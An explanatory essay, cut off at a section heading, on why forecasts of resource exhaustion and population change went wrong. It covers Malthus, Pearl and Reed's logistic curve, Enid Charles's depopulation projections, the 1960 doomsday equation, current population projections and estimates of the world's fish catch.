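# Why past forecasts of resource exhaustion and population collapse were wrong

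## What a forecast of exhaustion consists of

An exhaustion forecast is a prediction that a growing population, or growing use of some material, will reach a physical limit around a particular date, with harmful results. Accounts of the subject usually start with Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published an essay on population in 1798. Later writers made similar forecasts about coal, oil, copper, farmland and fish, and many of their dates have passed without the predicted shortage.

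A forecast of exhaustion consists of four claims: that resource use or population follows a measured trend, that the resource allows only a certain maximum quantity or rate, that the trend will reach this limit around a certain date, and that harm such as famine or economic decline will follow.

Some of a forecast's four claims can be right while others are wrong. Suppose a village burns 20 cartloads of peat a year from a bog that holds 1,000, and a surveyor predicts cold houses in 50 years. The villagers may keep burning 20 loads a year and dig the last one in the fiftieth year, as the surveyor said. If a railway has meanwhile brought cheap coal, the houses are warm and only the fourth claim, the consequence, is false. If instead the bog holds twice the surveyor's figure and no railway comes, the houses go cold after 100 years, and the surveyor had the wrong ceiling and the wrong date but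 the right consequence. People would say the forecast failed in both cases, but the surveyor's mistake is different in each.

Peat forms so slowly that the bog is in practice a stock resource, a quantity that use reduces, like ore in a mine. The ceiling for a stock is the total amount, so any use brings exhaustion closer. Fish and grass are flow resources, which renew themselves at a limited rate, and that rate is their ceiling. Fishermen can take a catch below it indefinitely, but a larger catch reduces the breeding population. In the village, coal was a substitute, meaning another material, source, method or behaviour that meets the same need.

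For populations, the ceiling is usually called carrying capacity, the population that an environment can support indefinitely under stated conditions. Penn State's *Resource Scarcity*, a set of economics course notes, defines the earth's carrying capacity as the largest number of people its resources can supply with food and water, and adds that this number has grown with technology, especially in farming. An estimate of carrying capacity therefore holds only for a given set of methods. A forecaster who treats it as a constant is also forecasting that the methods will not change, usually without arguing for it.

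### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the factor that actually limits an outcome, so that more of any other factor alone would not raise it. The idea comes from nineteenth-century agricultural science. Carl Sprengel formulated it and the chemist Justus von Liebig made it popular, which is why it bears the name Liebig's law of the minimum: a crop grows only as far as the nutrient in shortest supply, relative to the crop's need, allows. In symbols, if one unit of output needs an amount *a* of each input, and the amount available is *x*, then

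output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ).

Here is a field with made-up round numbers.

| Input | Needed per tonne of grain | Available | Harvest this input would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 25 kg | 50 kg | 2 tonnes |
| Water | 500 m³ | 1,500 m³ | 3 tonnes |
| Phosphorus | 5 kg | 20 kg | 4 tonnes |

Nitrogen limits the harvest to 2 tonnes, so doubling the phosphorus adds nothing. Doubling the nitrogen provides enough for 4 tonnes, but the harvest rises only to 3 because water is now the limit. If the farmer then irrigates generously, the harvest rises to 4 tonnes and no further, because both nitrogen and phosphorus are at their limits.

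An observer who had measured the nitrogen perfectly would have been right about a ceiling of 2 tonnes, but only until someone added a sack of fertiliser. An optimist who expected the sack to double the harvest would also have been wrong. An observer who had studied only phosphorus would have correctly calculated that it allowed 4 tonnes, but that figure would not have helped predict the harvest.

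The minimum rule is a simplification even for crops. Inputs interact, two of them can limit growth at once, and agronomists have criticised the rule as an account of why yields vary. The rule also assumes that no input can replace another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero under this rule.

### Malthus's argument of 1798

Malthus thought that land constrained everyone by limiting food. He first made the case in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, a short anonymous book that he later rewrote and enlarged under his own name, through a sixth edition in 1826. The first version starts from the premises that people need food and that the attraction between the sexes will stay about as strong as it is.

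The population of the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, had doubled in 25 years, and Malthus took this as the growth rate of an unchecked population. Such growth is geometric, meaning that the total is multiplied by the same factor in each period. He assumed that food production could grow only arithmetically, by the same amount in each period. He thought Britain might double its produce in the first 25 years, but "the very utmost that we can conceive" for the next 25 was another increase of the same size.

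Malthus put the population of Britain at seven million and assumed that the island produced just enough food to feed them. After *n* periods of 25 years, an unchecked population would reach 7 × 2ⁿ million, but the food would support only 7 × (*n* + 1) million.

| Years | Unchecked population (millions) | People the food supports (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
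| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

The people in the last column could not exist, because there would be no food for them. Malthus reasoned that if population could grow this fast and food could not, something must always be holding population down. He named two kinds of check. The preventive check reduces births, because people who foresee the difficulty of raising a family marry late or not at all. The positive check increases deaths, above all among poor families who cannot feed and look after their children properly. He thought famine came last, when disease and war had not reduced the population enough.

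He also described how people would experience the pressure from year to year. Population grows a little faster than the food supply, so wages fall and food prices rise. Poor couples put off marriage. Because labour is cheap, farmers hire more workers and cultivate new land. The food supply catches up, life becomes tolerable, and the cycle starts again.

Malthus's essay sets no date for a world collapse. The French philosopher Condorcet had thought population would outgrow its food supply only in the remote future, and Malthus replied that this had begun long ago and had continued throughout recorded history. His essay therefore has every part of an exhaustion forecast except the date: a trend (though a potential one, borrowed from America), a ceiling that rises in a straight line, and a harmful consequence.

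Popular accounts often miss this and mix up the editions. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology and growth, is right that Malthus took scarcity as given and asked how to live with it, and that he offered hardly any argument that food supply would grow in a straight line. But it also says he thought delayed marriage and abstinence could avert catastrophe, which is closer to the later editions. In 1798 he classed every check on population as misery or vice, and he didn't add "moral restraint", which was neither, until 1803. Max More claims in *Limits of Limits to Growth* that Malthus recommended in 1798 that society help disease and famine along, but the passage comes from a later edition, in a chapter on what would follow if people rejected moral restraint.

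### How well the model fits the world before industry

Economists have since turned the essay into a model that they can test. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, build it on two assumptions: people who are better off raise more surviving children, and extra workers on a fixed amount of land each add less than the one before. Income per worker is

*y* = (*AX*/*L*)^α,

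where *X* is land, *A* the level of technology, *L* the number of workers and α a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for example, that α is one half and that *AX* and *L* are both 100, so that income is 1. Suppose also that the number of children each adult raises to adulthood equals income. An invention then quadruples *A*, and income doubles to 2. The next generation is twice as large, with 200 workers, and its income is only 1.41. The one after has about 283 workers and an income of 1.19. Population continues to grow towards 400 and income falls back towards 1, so the invention eventually produces four times as many people, each as poor as before.

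Ashraf and Galor looked for this pattern across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Population was denser where land was more productive and where people had taken up farming earlier, which the two economists use as a stand-in for better technology. Neither advantage had a statistically significant effect on income per person, and the estimated effects on income were about a tenth the size of those on density. The income result is less certain than the density result, because income figures for the year 1000 are largely educated guesses, and guesses that cluster around subsistence would hide a real difference.

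England has better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, plot real wages against population from 1250 to 1860. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose a great deal. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same population would have earned more in 1630. The paper's estimate of productivity growth before 1600 is zero.

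A larger population did lower wages, but higher wages had only a weak effect on population growth. In the same estimates, a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and England took more than a century to recover half of a population loss from plague. Researchers dispute how far this holds elsewhere. Some studies put the time needed to recover half of a loss at one to three decades, while Arnaud Deseau argues that adjustment is slow because changes in marriage, births and deaths take generations to have their full effect. Two earlier studies of England, cited by Bouscasse and colleagues, put it at 107 and 431 years. Because the estimates vary so widely, nobody could have used the model to predict when a crisis would come, even in the centuries it describes best.

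Germany fits less well. Pfister and Fertig (2020), in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, measure the two checks as the response of birth rates and death rates to the real wage. The wage fell steeply from 1730 to 1799, and the checks did not restore it. Births responded only partly. Deaths jumped in years when food was expensive but had no long-run relation to the wage, so the population kept growing as it got poorer. Ohler (2024), in *Malthus in Germany?*, finds something similar at the level of families, using records of 150,000 people from the county of Wittgenstein between 1600 and 1850. The richest families had about one more child than others, as the preventive check implies. Their children were no more likely to survive, which is hard to reconcile with a positive check that falls mainly on the poor.

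### The premises that failed

Malthus wrote at an unlucky moment. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity had been growing by 2 percent a decade since about 1600, but the population was rising so fast in the late eighteenth century that real wages stood still. Anyone looking at wages in 1798 would have seen population growth holding them down, as it had in the past. After 1810 productivity growth rose to 5 percent a decade. Land was also ceasing to be the binding constraint, which mattered at least as much. An economy that runs on wood and horses needs land for its energy as well as its food, whereas steam engines burned coal from mines. The three economists infer that land's part in production was shrinking quickly, because labour and capital grew very rapidly after 1760 while land rents rose only modestly.

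Malthus also applied his two ratios to the whole world, starting from a thousand million people, and found that after 225 years population would stand to food as 512 to 10. Those years ran out in 2023. World population has grown from about one billion to just over eight billion, which is less than the tenfold increase in food that he was willing to grant, so population growth alone does not refute him. The stronger evidence against him is that people also eat better than they did, as both Penn State and More point out. If population always pressed against the food supply, diets should not have improved. Food did not grow in equal steps either. Direct evidence for Malthus's own time is thin. *The Growth of World Agricultural Production, 1800–1938* (2004) has only scattered figures for the early nineteenth century, and its yearly series starts in 1870. But in the half-century to about 2012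 the world's food supply tripled, which added far more than two of his 25-year steps would have.

Migration made the number of births a country could sustain less dependent on its own land. Blanc and Wacziarg (2025) argue in *Malthusian Migrations* that the Americas relieved population pressure in Europe, where high fertility produced more workers than the land could employ well, because many of those workers emigrated.

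The premise that failed most completely was Malthus's claim that prosperity raises the number of surviving children, who then use up the gains. Germany still followed this pattern between 1815 and 1870, when its population grew twice as fast as in the eighteenth century and technology, by Pfister and Fertig's account, improved just fast enough to keep wages from falling. Later, rising prosperity came with fewer children instead. Ehrlich and Kim, in *Endogenous Fertility, Mortality, and Economic Growth*, start from the fact that developing economies since the Industrial Revolution, and Asian ones more recently, have combined steadily rising incomes with sharply falling fertility. The economist Ester Boserup offered one explanation, that better technology brings women more schooling and more paid work, and they have fewer children. *Socio-ecological trajectories in a rural Austrian region from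 1961 to 2011* simulates this explanation alongside a Malthusian one.

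## Population curves carried past their data

Malthus reasoned from a single growth rate, taken from America. Later forecasters had a century or more of census counts, and some hoped to estimate the maximum population from those counts alone. If a population grows more slowly as it nears its limit, a forecaster should be able to infer that limit from how growth slows, without knowing anything about farmland or diets.

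### Three growth equations

In the equations below, *N* is the population, *t* is time in years and d*N*/d*t* is the number of people added per year. Malthus's geometric growth is the exponential curve:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, so *N* = *N*₀e^(*rt*).

The growth rate *r* is constant, so a crowded country adds as many people per head as a sparsely populated one. The curve has no upper limit, but it stays finite at every date.

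The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst thought that limited resources must slow such growth. His logistic curve, from 1838, is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), so *N* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1)e^(−*rt*)).

While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When the population reaches half of the maximum *K*, the growth rate per person has dropped to half of *r*, and at *K* growth stops. Anyone who uses the curve assumes that each additional person lowers this rate by the same amount, and that *K* never changes.

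Hyperbolic growth goes the other way:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*, so *N* = *C*/(*t*ₛ − *t*).

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is the population *N* divided by a constant *C*, so twice as many people add four times as many each year. The population doubles in half the time left before the year *t*ₛ. With 60 years left it doubles in 30, then in 15, then in seven and a half, and at *t*ₛ it is infinite. No real population can become infinite, so a forecaster who fits a hyperbola knows that the curve will fail before *t*ₛ, but not when.

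The logistic curve has a less obvious problem. For example, two populations could both start at 1 and at first grow by 3 percent a year, but one has a maximum of 200 and the other a maximum of 1,000.

| Years | No maximum (exponential) | Maximum 1,000 | Maximum 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4.48 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| 150 | 90 | 83 | 62 |
| 200 | 403 | 288 | 134 |

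After 50 years the two logistic populations differ by only about 1.4 percent, although one ceiling is five times the other. A modest undercount in one census would hide that difference. The lower ceiling has reduced the growth rate from 3 percent to about 2.93 percent and the higher one to about 2.99 percent, and an ordinary epidemic disturbs growth by more than that. The populations don't differ by a factor of two until 200 years have passed, and by then the smaller one has reached two thirds of its maximum. Forecasters can therefore estimate the ceiling *K* clearly from the counts only when there is little growth left to forecast.

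### Pearl and Reed's maximum for the United States

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, both at Johns Hopkins University, fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve levelled off at about 197 million people and had its midpoint in 1914, after which growth would slow. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, credit the pair with introducing the concept of carrying capacity, but Pearl and Reed derived the 197 million from thirteen census counts, not from a survey of resources.

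The table sets their curve against the later censuses, in millions.

| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve | Census |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107 | 106 |
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2000 | 185 | 281 |

The logistic curve that Pearl and Reed fitted to the US population in 1920 was still within 2 percent of the census in 1950. By 1970 it was 35 million too low, and the population had passed the curve's predicted maximum in about 1967.

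Pearl and Reed had better data than the forecaster in the 50-year example, because the 92 million Americans of 1910 were already nearly half of the 197 million ceiling they predicted. Their data showed a slowdown, but they got its cause wrong. American families had been getting smaller for a century, and the logistic equation treats any slowdown in growth as the effect of a country filling up. After the Second World War families grew again, and the population passed the ceiling although the land area had not changed.

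### The depopulation scare of the 1930s

Many demographers in the 1930s worried instead that populations would shrink. In 1935 the British statistician Enid Charles published projections for England and Wales, which then had about 40 million people. She projected the population by age rather than fitting a curve to the totals. Starting with the number of women at each age, she worked out how many would survive and how many daughters they would have at given rates, then repeated the calculation for later years.

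Demographers still project populations in this way. The method works well for a decade or two because most of the people it counts are already alive. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz gives falling school attendance and rising numbers of pensioners as examples of accurate forecasts that people disregarded. Further ahead, the result depends mostly on how many children women not yet born will have, which the forecaster has to assume.

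In one projection Charles held birth and death rates at their 1933 levels, and the population fell to about 20 million by 2035. In another she assumed both would keep falling as they had in recent years, and it fell to about 4.4 million. English fertility in 1933 was low enough that 100 women would have only about 75 daughters who lived to have children of their own. At that rate they would have 56 granddaughters and 42 great-granddaughters, so the numbers follow the same exponential curve, with a negative growth rate.

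England and Wales now have about 60 million people. Fertility rose from 1.7 children per woman in 1933 to 2.9 in 1964, and annual births rose from about 580,000 to 876,000. The government appointed a Royal Commission on Population in 1944, and by the time it reported in 1949, the baby boom had begun. Later immigration and longer lives also increased the population.

Part of Charles's error came from the way demographers measure fertility. The annual rate adds up the births to women of all ages in one year. It drops when couples put off having children during a slump, as some did in the 1930s, even if they have just as many in the end. But postponement can't be the whole explanation, because women born in the mid-1930s had an average of 2.4 children each, more than enough to replace themselves. A new generation wanted larger families, and Charles could not have known this from the birth rates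 of 1933.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

By 1960 the fear had reversed again. That November Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They started from the idea that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and work together against natural hazards. A larger human population might therefore grow faster per head, where a larger population of flies grows more slowly. To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

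*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically the hyperbola described above. It typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent.

The 1960 forecast was unusual for its kind because it had no resource ceiling. The three researchers thought that technology had always kept people fed and would do so for at least three more generations. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that this broke with a tradition going back to Malthus. The researchers wrote that their descendants would not starve but be "squeezed to death". Taken literally, their formula puts one person on every square metre of land on earth only about eleven hours before the predicted end.

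The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The fitted value, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, so von Foerster could put his birthday, 13 November, in the title. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The three researchers also claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation, with the evidence available in his time, to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates close in on one date because growth kept accelerating along roughly the same curve between Charlemagne and Napoleon. That is no evidence that the acceleration would continue after 1960. Charlemagne also had no figures for world population, and the early estimates are modern reconstructions. Extrapolated backwards, the formula puts the first human being some 200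 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the researchers themselves pointed out.

Set against United Nations estimates, in billions, the formula did as follows.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In 1975 the world's population was ahead of the doomsday formula's schedule. The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner redid the calculation from the 1972 population and got 2026 again. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 contribution to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, thinks the formula began to lose accuracy in about 1993.

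Yet the pattern of growth had changed much earlier. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year, when the formula implied only about 1.6 percent. The real rate then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. Because population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s, the curve took another twenty years to catch up. Anyone who checked the forecast the obvious way, by comparing totals, would have thought it sound for two decades after its main assumption had failed.

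The assumption had to fail eventually anyway. From about 1991, the formula required the world's population to grow by more than 2.8 percent a year, faster than the American settler population whose doubling in 25 years had impressed Malthus. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the population would have had to double every six months, which is less than the length of a pregnancy.

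### Why the hyperbola fitted for so long

A formula with three fitted numbers that tracks world population for centuries probably reflects some real process. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, find that process in a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer accepts Malthus's premise that population rises to the number that available technology can feed. He also assumes that everyone is equally likely to invent something, so technology improves faster when there are more people.

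If a population grows from 10 million to 100 million, it has ten times as many inventors, so technology improves ten times as fast and the population's growth rate is ten times as high. Since the population is also ten times as large, it adds a hundred times as many people each year, which is why the hyperbolic equation contains *N*².

Historians object that mankind was not one communicating population for most of this time. The people of Tasmania, for example, did not benefit from inventions made in China. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a belt from North Africa and Europe to the Pacific coast of Asia, where innovations such as iron-working spread within a few centuries. This seems a fair answer for a curve of total world population, which Tasmania's few thousand people barely affect.

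In the model, the hyperbola holds only while people turn extra food into extra surviving children. In the second half of the twentieth century, birth rates fell across most of the world, and more inventors no longer led to more births.

A curve that closely fits past data may still fail beyond them. Korotayev and Malkov fitted a hyperbola to population data for the years 1 to 1973, which moved the date of infinite population from 2026 to 2014. They then fitted a similar curve to estimates of world economic output over the same period, and it reached infinity on 23 July 2005. Both curves account for more than 99.8 percent of the variation in the data, but this is a weak test for a series that rises so steeply. The last few values dominate the calculation, so any curve that rises sharply at the right time will score well.

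### Projection or forecast

Von Foerster used the equation to get attention and wanted birth control, according to *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a 1960 news report in Time, so it would be unfair to say he expected an infinite population. His paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half of its level at the time. Among the means it mentions are legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that critics who call the paper a failed prediction have missed its humour, and that von Foerster expected some kind of limit to develop in time.

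In the interview with Gibbs, Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing that people might choose to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but less so of the paper, which at least discussed smaller families. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk points out, so the cut the three researchers asked for did take place. They had thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange, but in most countries it happened without any special tax on a third child.

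Demographers immediately attacked the paper for its prediction, its lack of a supporting model and what Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues call its "suspicious simplicity". The three researchers answered letters in *Science* in 1961 and published a further reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", in April 1962. A projection usually means a calculation of what will happen if certain rates continue, while a forecast also claims that they will continue. Official demographers prefer to call their figures projections, which leaves readers to decide whether to believe them.

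By this standard, the doomsday paper contained both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection, since it says what will happen "if" population grows as it has for two thousand years, but the text also claims that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is a forecast. Each of Charles's projections was correct on its own assumptions, but people worried about them as forecasts. The distinction is useful, but it can also protect a bad assumption, because a projection can be correct on its own terms even if its rates were poorly chosen. Both Charles and von Foerster chose the recent trend.

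Friday 13 November 2026 passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, in a year when many governments were worrying about too few births.

### A new peak date from the same curve

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) fitted curves to population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the hyperbola describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before then followed a much slower curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also find that the doomsday equation works for about 290 years of the industrial era, with a reversal over the past six decades. If they are right, the 1960 paper described two thousand years of growth with a pattern that held for only about three hundred.

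Yakovenko's extrapolated year of infinity is 2030. To avoid the infinity, he replaces the time remaining with a quantity that cannot shrink to zero:

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²).

Long before 2030, the extra term of 32 years hardly matters and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. In 2030 the square root reaches its minimum of 32, and the population peaks at *C*/32, or 8.23 billion. The population then falls the same way it rose, so the formula gives 5.82 billion people in 2062, about as many as there were 32 years before the peak. This decline comes from the formula he chose, since his data end in 2023 and contain no decline.

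The year is also uncertain. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette had earlier fitted the population data up to 2000 with the population reaching infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and that the later dates also gave decent fits. He rejects these because with them his square-root formula cannot match the figures after 2000, but a different way of bending the curve might. The two logistic curves had the same problem, since their early values hardly depended on the ceiling.

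Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which put the population at 8.062 billion in 2023. His fit allowed for only 168 million more people by 2030, or 24 million a year, for a total of 8.23 billion. The World Bank's figure for 2024 is about 8.14 billion, some 80 million more than the year before, and two more years of similar growth would take the total past 8.23 billion in 2026. The United Nations count that DeGeurin cites had reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026. Yakovenko warns that his fit need not apply to that count, but it is only slightly higher than the World Bank's.

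The predicted decline is harder to defend than the peak. A fall from 8.23 to 5.82 billion in 32 years means losing an average of 75 million people a year. The world now has about 130 million births and a little over 60 million deaths a year. Even if annual deaths rose to 90 million as the population aged, births would have to average 15 million, about a ninth of the present number, starting almost at once. This can't happen without a catastrophe. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two later and considers such a delay minuscule on the scale of human history. That is true, but the delay is long for a forecast published in 2025 that put the peak only five years away.

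### Present projections and the case for a long decline

The United Nations uses much the same method as Charles, calculating births and deaths by age separately for each country. It projects that the world's population will reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), a July article in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, gives the same figure.

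Some economists expect the peak much sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University put it at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to *新研究* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻). They estimate that global fertility in 2026 is about 2.2 children per woman or lower, close to and possibly below the level at which a generation replaces itself.

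The two projections differ by 1.3 billion people and about thirty years, mainly because they make different assumptions about future births. The United Nations assumes fertility will recover a little in countries where it is now very low, because this has happened in some places before. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author examined more than 200 countries and territories since 1950 and found fertility still trending downward in 219 of them, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any. Neither assumption is unreasonable. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues note that published forecasts for 2100 range from 4 or 5 billion people to 15 billion.

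In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the world's population will not level off after it peaks. As long as women have fewer than about 2.1 children on average, each generation will be smaller than the last. At 1.6 children, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the one before, and the population halves roughly every 75 years. On a graph covering thousands of years, today's population of billions would look like a spike.

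This is Charles's arithmetic applied to the whole world, and it shares her most doubtful assumption, that fertility below replacement will last for generations. It also assumes that the decline won't cause changes that reverse it. A shrinking population might have cheaper housing, governments that pay parents far more than they do now, or a growing share of people from communities that prefer large families. Nobody knows how strong such effects would be. The horizon is also longer. Charles looked a century ahead, while IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a new study by the demographer Samir KC that covers 200 countries and territories to 2300.

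However, the evidence for low fertility is much better now than it was in 1935, when Charles had a few years of low birth rates during an economic slump. Fertility in Japan and Germany has been below replacement for about half a century, through booms and recessions. Postponed births cannot explain this, because women there have finished their childbearing years with fewer than two children on average. The decline has also spread to poor countries and to people with little schooling, whose larger families earlier projections relied on to keep the world population growing.

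Spears and Geruso's most striking evidence is that, in records since 1950, no country where average lifetime births fell below 1.9 has returned to replacement. This is a good reason to doubt that birth rates will recover on their own. But those records leave out the 1930s, when England and Wales had an annual rate of 1.7 births per woman and later went on to have a baby boom.

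## Fishing catches: a correct ceiling and a wrong forecast

Pearl and Reed had to infer a maximum population from the bend in a curve. Fisheries scientists could study their limit more directly by trying to measure what it depends on: how much plant life the sea grows, what eats it, and how much fish a well-worked fishing ground yields year after year. Because fish are a flow resource, the limit is a yearly tonnage, and by the early 1970s several scientists had put it at about 100 million tonnes. Recorded catches of wild fish have never exceeded that figure, but the best-known forecast based on it was badly wrong.

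### Estimates of what the sea can yield

In *Trends in use and prospects for the future harvest of world fisheries resources* (1972), Sprague and Arnold found estimates ranging from 20 million to 1,000 million tonnes a year. The table gives a selection, mostly from a review by the biologist George Rounsefell in the Marine Science Institute's *Journal of Marine Science*, Vol. 1, No. 3 (1971).

| Year | Who made the estimate | Million tonnes a year |
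|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Thompson | 22 |
| 1962 | Graham and Edwards, from known fishing grounds | 60 |
| 1962 | Graham and Edwards, from the food chain | 115 |
| 1965 | Schaefer | 200 |
| 1969 | Ryther | 100 |
| 1969 | A US government commission on marine science | 400–500 |
| 1970 | Gulland | 100 |
| 1971 | Rounsefell | 93 |

Most of the early figures were educated guesses, according to the book chapter *What is the real state of global fish populations?* (2010). The marine catch passed Thompson's figure of 22 million tonnes within a few years and was 31 million in 1959. The biologist Wilbert Chapman's estimate was far higher than even the American commission's. Huppert recounts in *Economic Constraints On Food Production From The Sea* that Chapman thought the sea could supply up to 2 billion tons a year if people ate its most abundant species, including Antarctic krill. Chapman's figure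 for the predatory fish that people like to eat was about 60 million tons.

The more serious estimates used two methods. The simpler one extrapolates from heavily fished grounds, so it works only if those grounds are typical. Graham and Edwards took the yield per acre of several North Atlantic banks and assumed that the rest of the world's productive continental shelf, about 24 million square kilometres, could yield as much per acre. This gave them 55 million tonnes, or a little over two tonnes per square kilometre, and they added a few million for open-water fish.

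The other method starts from the microscopic plants that feed nearly everything in the sea. Small animals eat the plants, larger animals eat the small ones, and at each step most of the food goes on keeping the eater alive, so only a fraction becomes new flesh. In symbols,

*F* = 10 × *C* × *e*ⁿ,

where *F* is the weight of fish produced in a year, *C* the carbon the plants take up, *e* the fraction passed on at each step and *n* the number of steps from plant to fish. The 10 converts carbon into the weight of live fish.

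For his 1969 estimate, John Ryther divided the ocean into three zones. The smallest consists of upwelling areas, where nutrient-rich deep water rises to the surface.

| Zone | Share of ocean area | Carbon taken up (billion tonnes) | Steps | Passed on at each step | Fish produced (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 90% | 16.3 | 5 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Coastal waters | 9.9% | 3.6 | 3 | 15% | 120 |
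| Upwelling areas | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 or 2 | 20% | 120 |

The open ocean grows four fifths of the sea's plants but hardly any of its fish, because the plants are so tiny that the food passes through five levels of eaters. Ryther estimated total fish production at about 240 million tonnes. Seals, birds and bigger fish eat some of these fish, and enough must survive to breed, so he put the sustainable catch at about 100 million tonnes.

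The estimate depends heavily on *e*. If animals in coastal waters pass on 10 percent at each step instead of 15, the coastal zone produces 36 million tonnes of fish, and if they pass on 20 percent it produces 288 million. Nobody had measured the fraction well enough to rule out either. Rounsefell also noted that the early measurements of plant growth were too low, and that correcting them would raise Ryther's 100 million to 145 million. His own estimates by the two methods were 94 and 93 million tonnes, but the two totals consisted of quite different fish, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

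The agreement around 100 million tonnes was partly luck. Pauly (1996), in *One hundred million tonnes of fish, and fisheries research*, complains that first guesses about such fractions had become "legitimized with age" and that the debate had turned circular. According to Rosenberg, Longo and colleagues (2014), in *Developing New Approaches to Global Stock Status Assessment and Fishery Production Potential*, Pauly suspected that Ryther's errors had cancelled out.

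John Gulland's figure deserves more trust, because he also used catch records and compared heavily fished regions with lightly fished ones. Gulland, who worked at the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), counted only the kinds of fish that people already caught in his 100 million tonnes. With krill, squid and small deep-water fish, the total rose to between 260 and 350 million. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves put the potential at up to 180 million tonnes, much of it in plankton-eating species that fishing fleets may never find worth catching. The ceiling of 100 million therefore depends on assumptions, as any estimate of carrying capacity does, in this case that tastes, prices and boats stay roughly as they are now.

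### The catch levels off

When Gulland made his estimate, the marine catch was about 60 million tonnes and growing by some 6 percent a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected 100 million tonnes within nine years and 200 million within 21. But growth fell to 1.7 percent a year in the 1970s, when Peru's huge anchovy fishery collapsed. Garcia and Newton (1995), in *Current Situation, Trends and Prospects in World Capture Fisheries*, show that growth recovered to 3.6 percent a year in the 1980s and that the catch peaked at 86.4 million tonnes in 1989, then fell.

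The wild catch has been nearly flat since then, so the predicted ceiling has held. FAO's latest world fisheries report, *SOFIA 2026* (2026), puts the catch at about 92 million tonnes in 2024, including inland waters, and between 86 and 94 million in every year since the late 1980s. These landings exclude the fish that crews throw back, mostly dead. Grainger and Garcia (1996), in *Patterns of Marine Fishery Landings and Future Prospects*, cite an estimate of 27 million tonnes of discards a year, which would have brought the true marine catch in the early 1990s to more than 110 million. The flat total also hides the fact that fleets moved to new stocks as they overfished the old ones.

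### Brown's forecast

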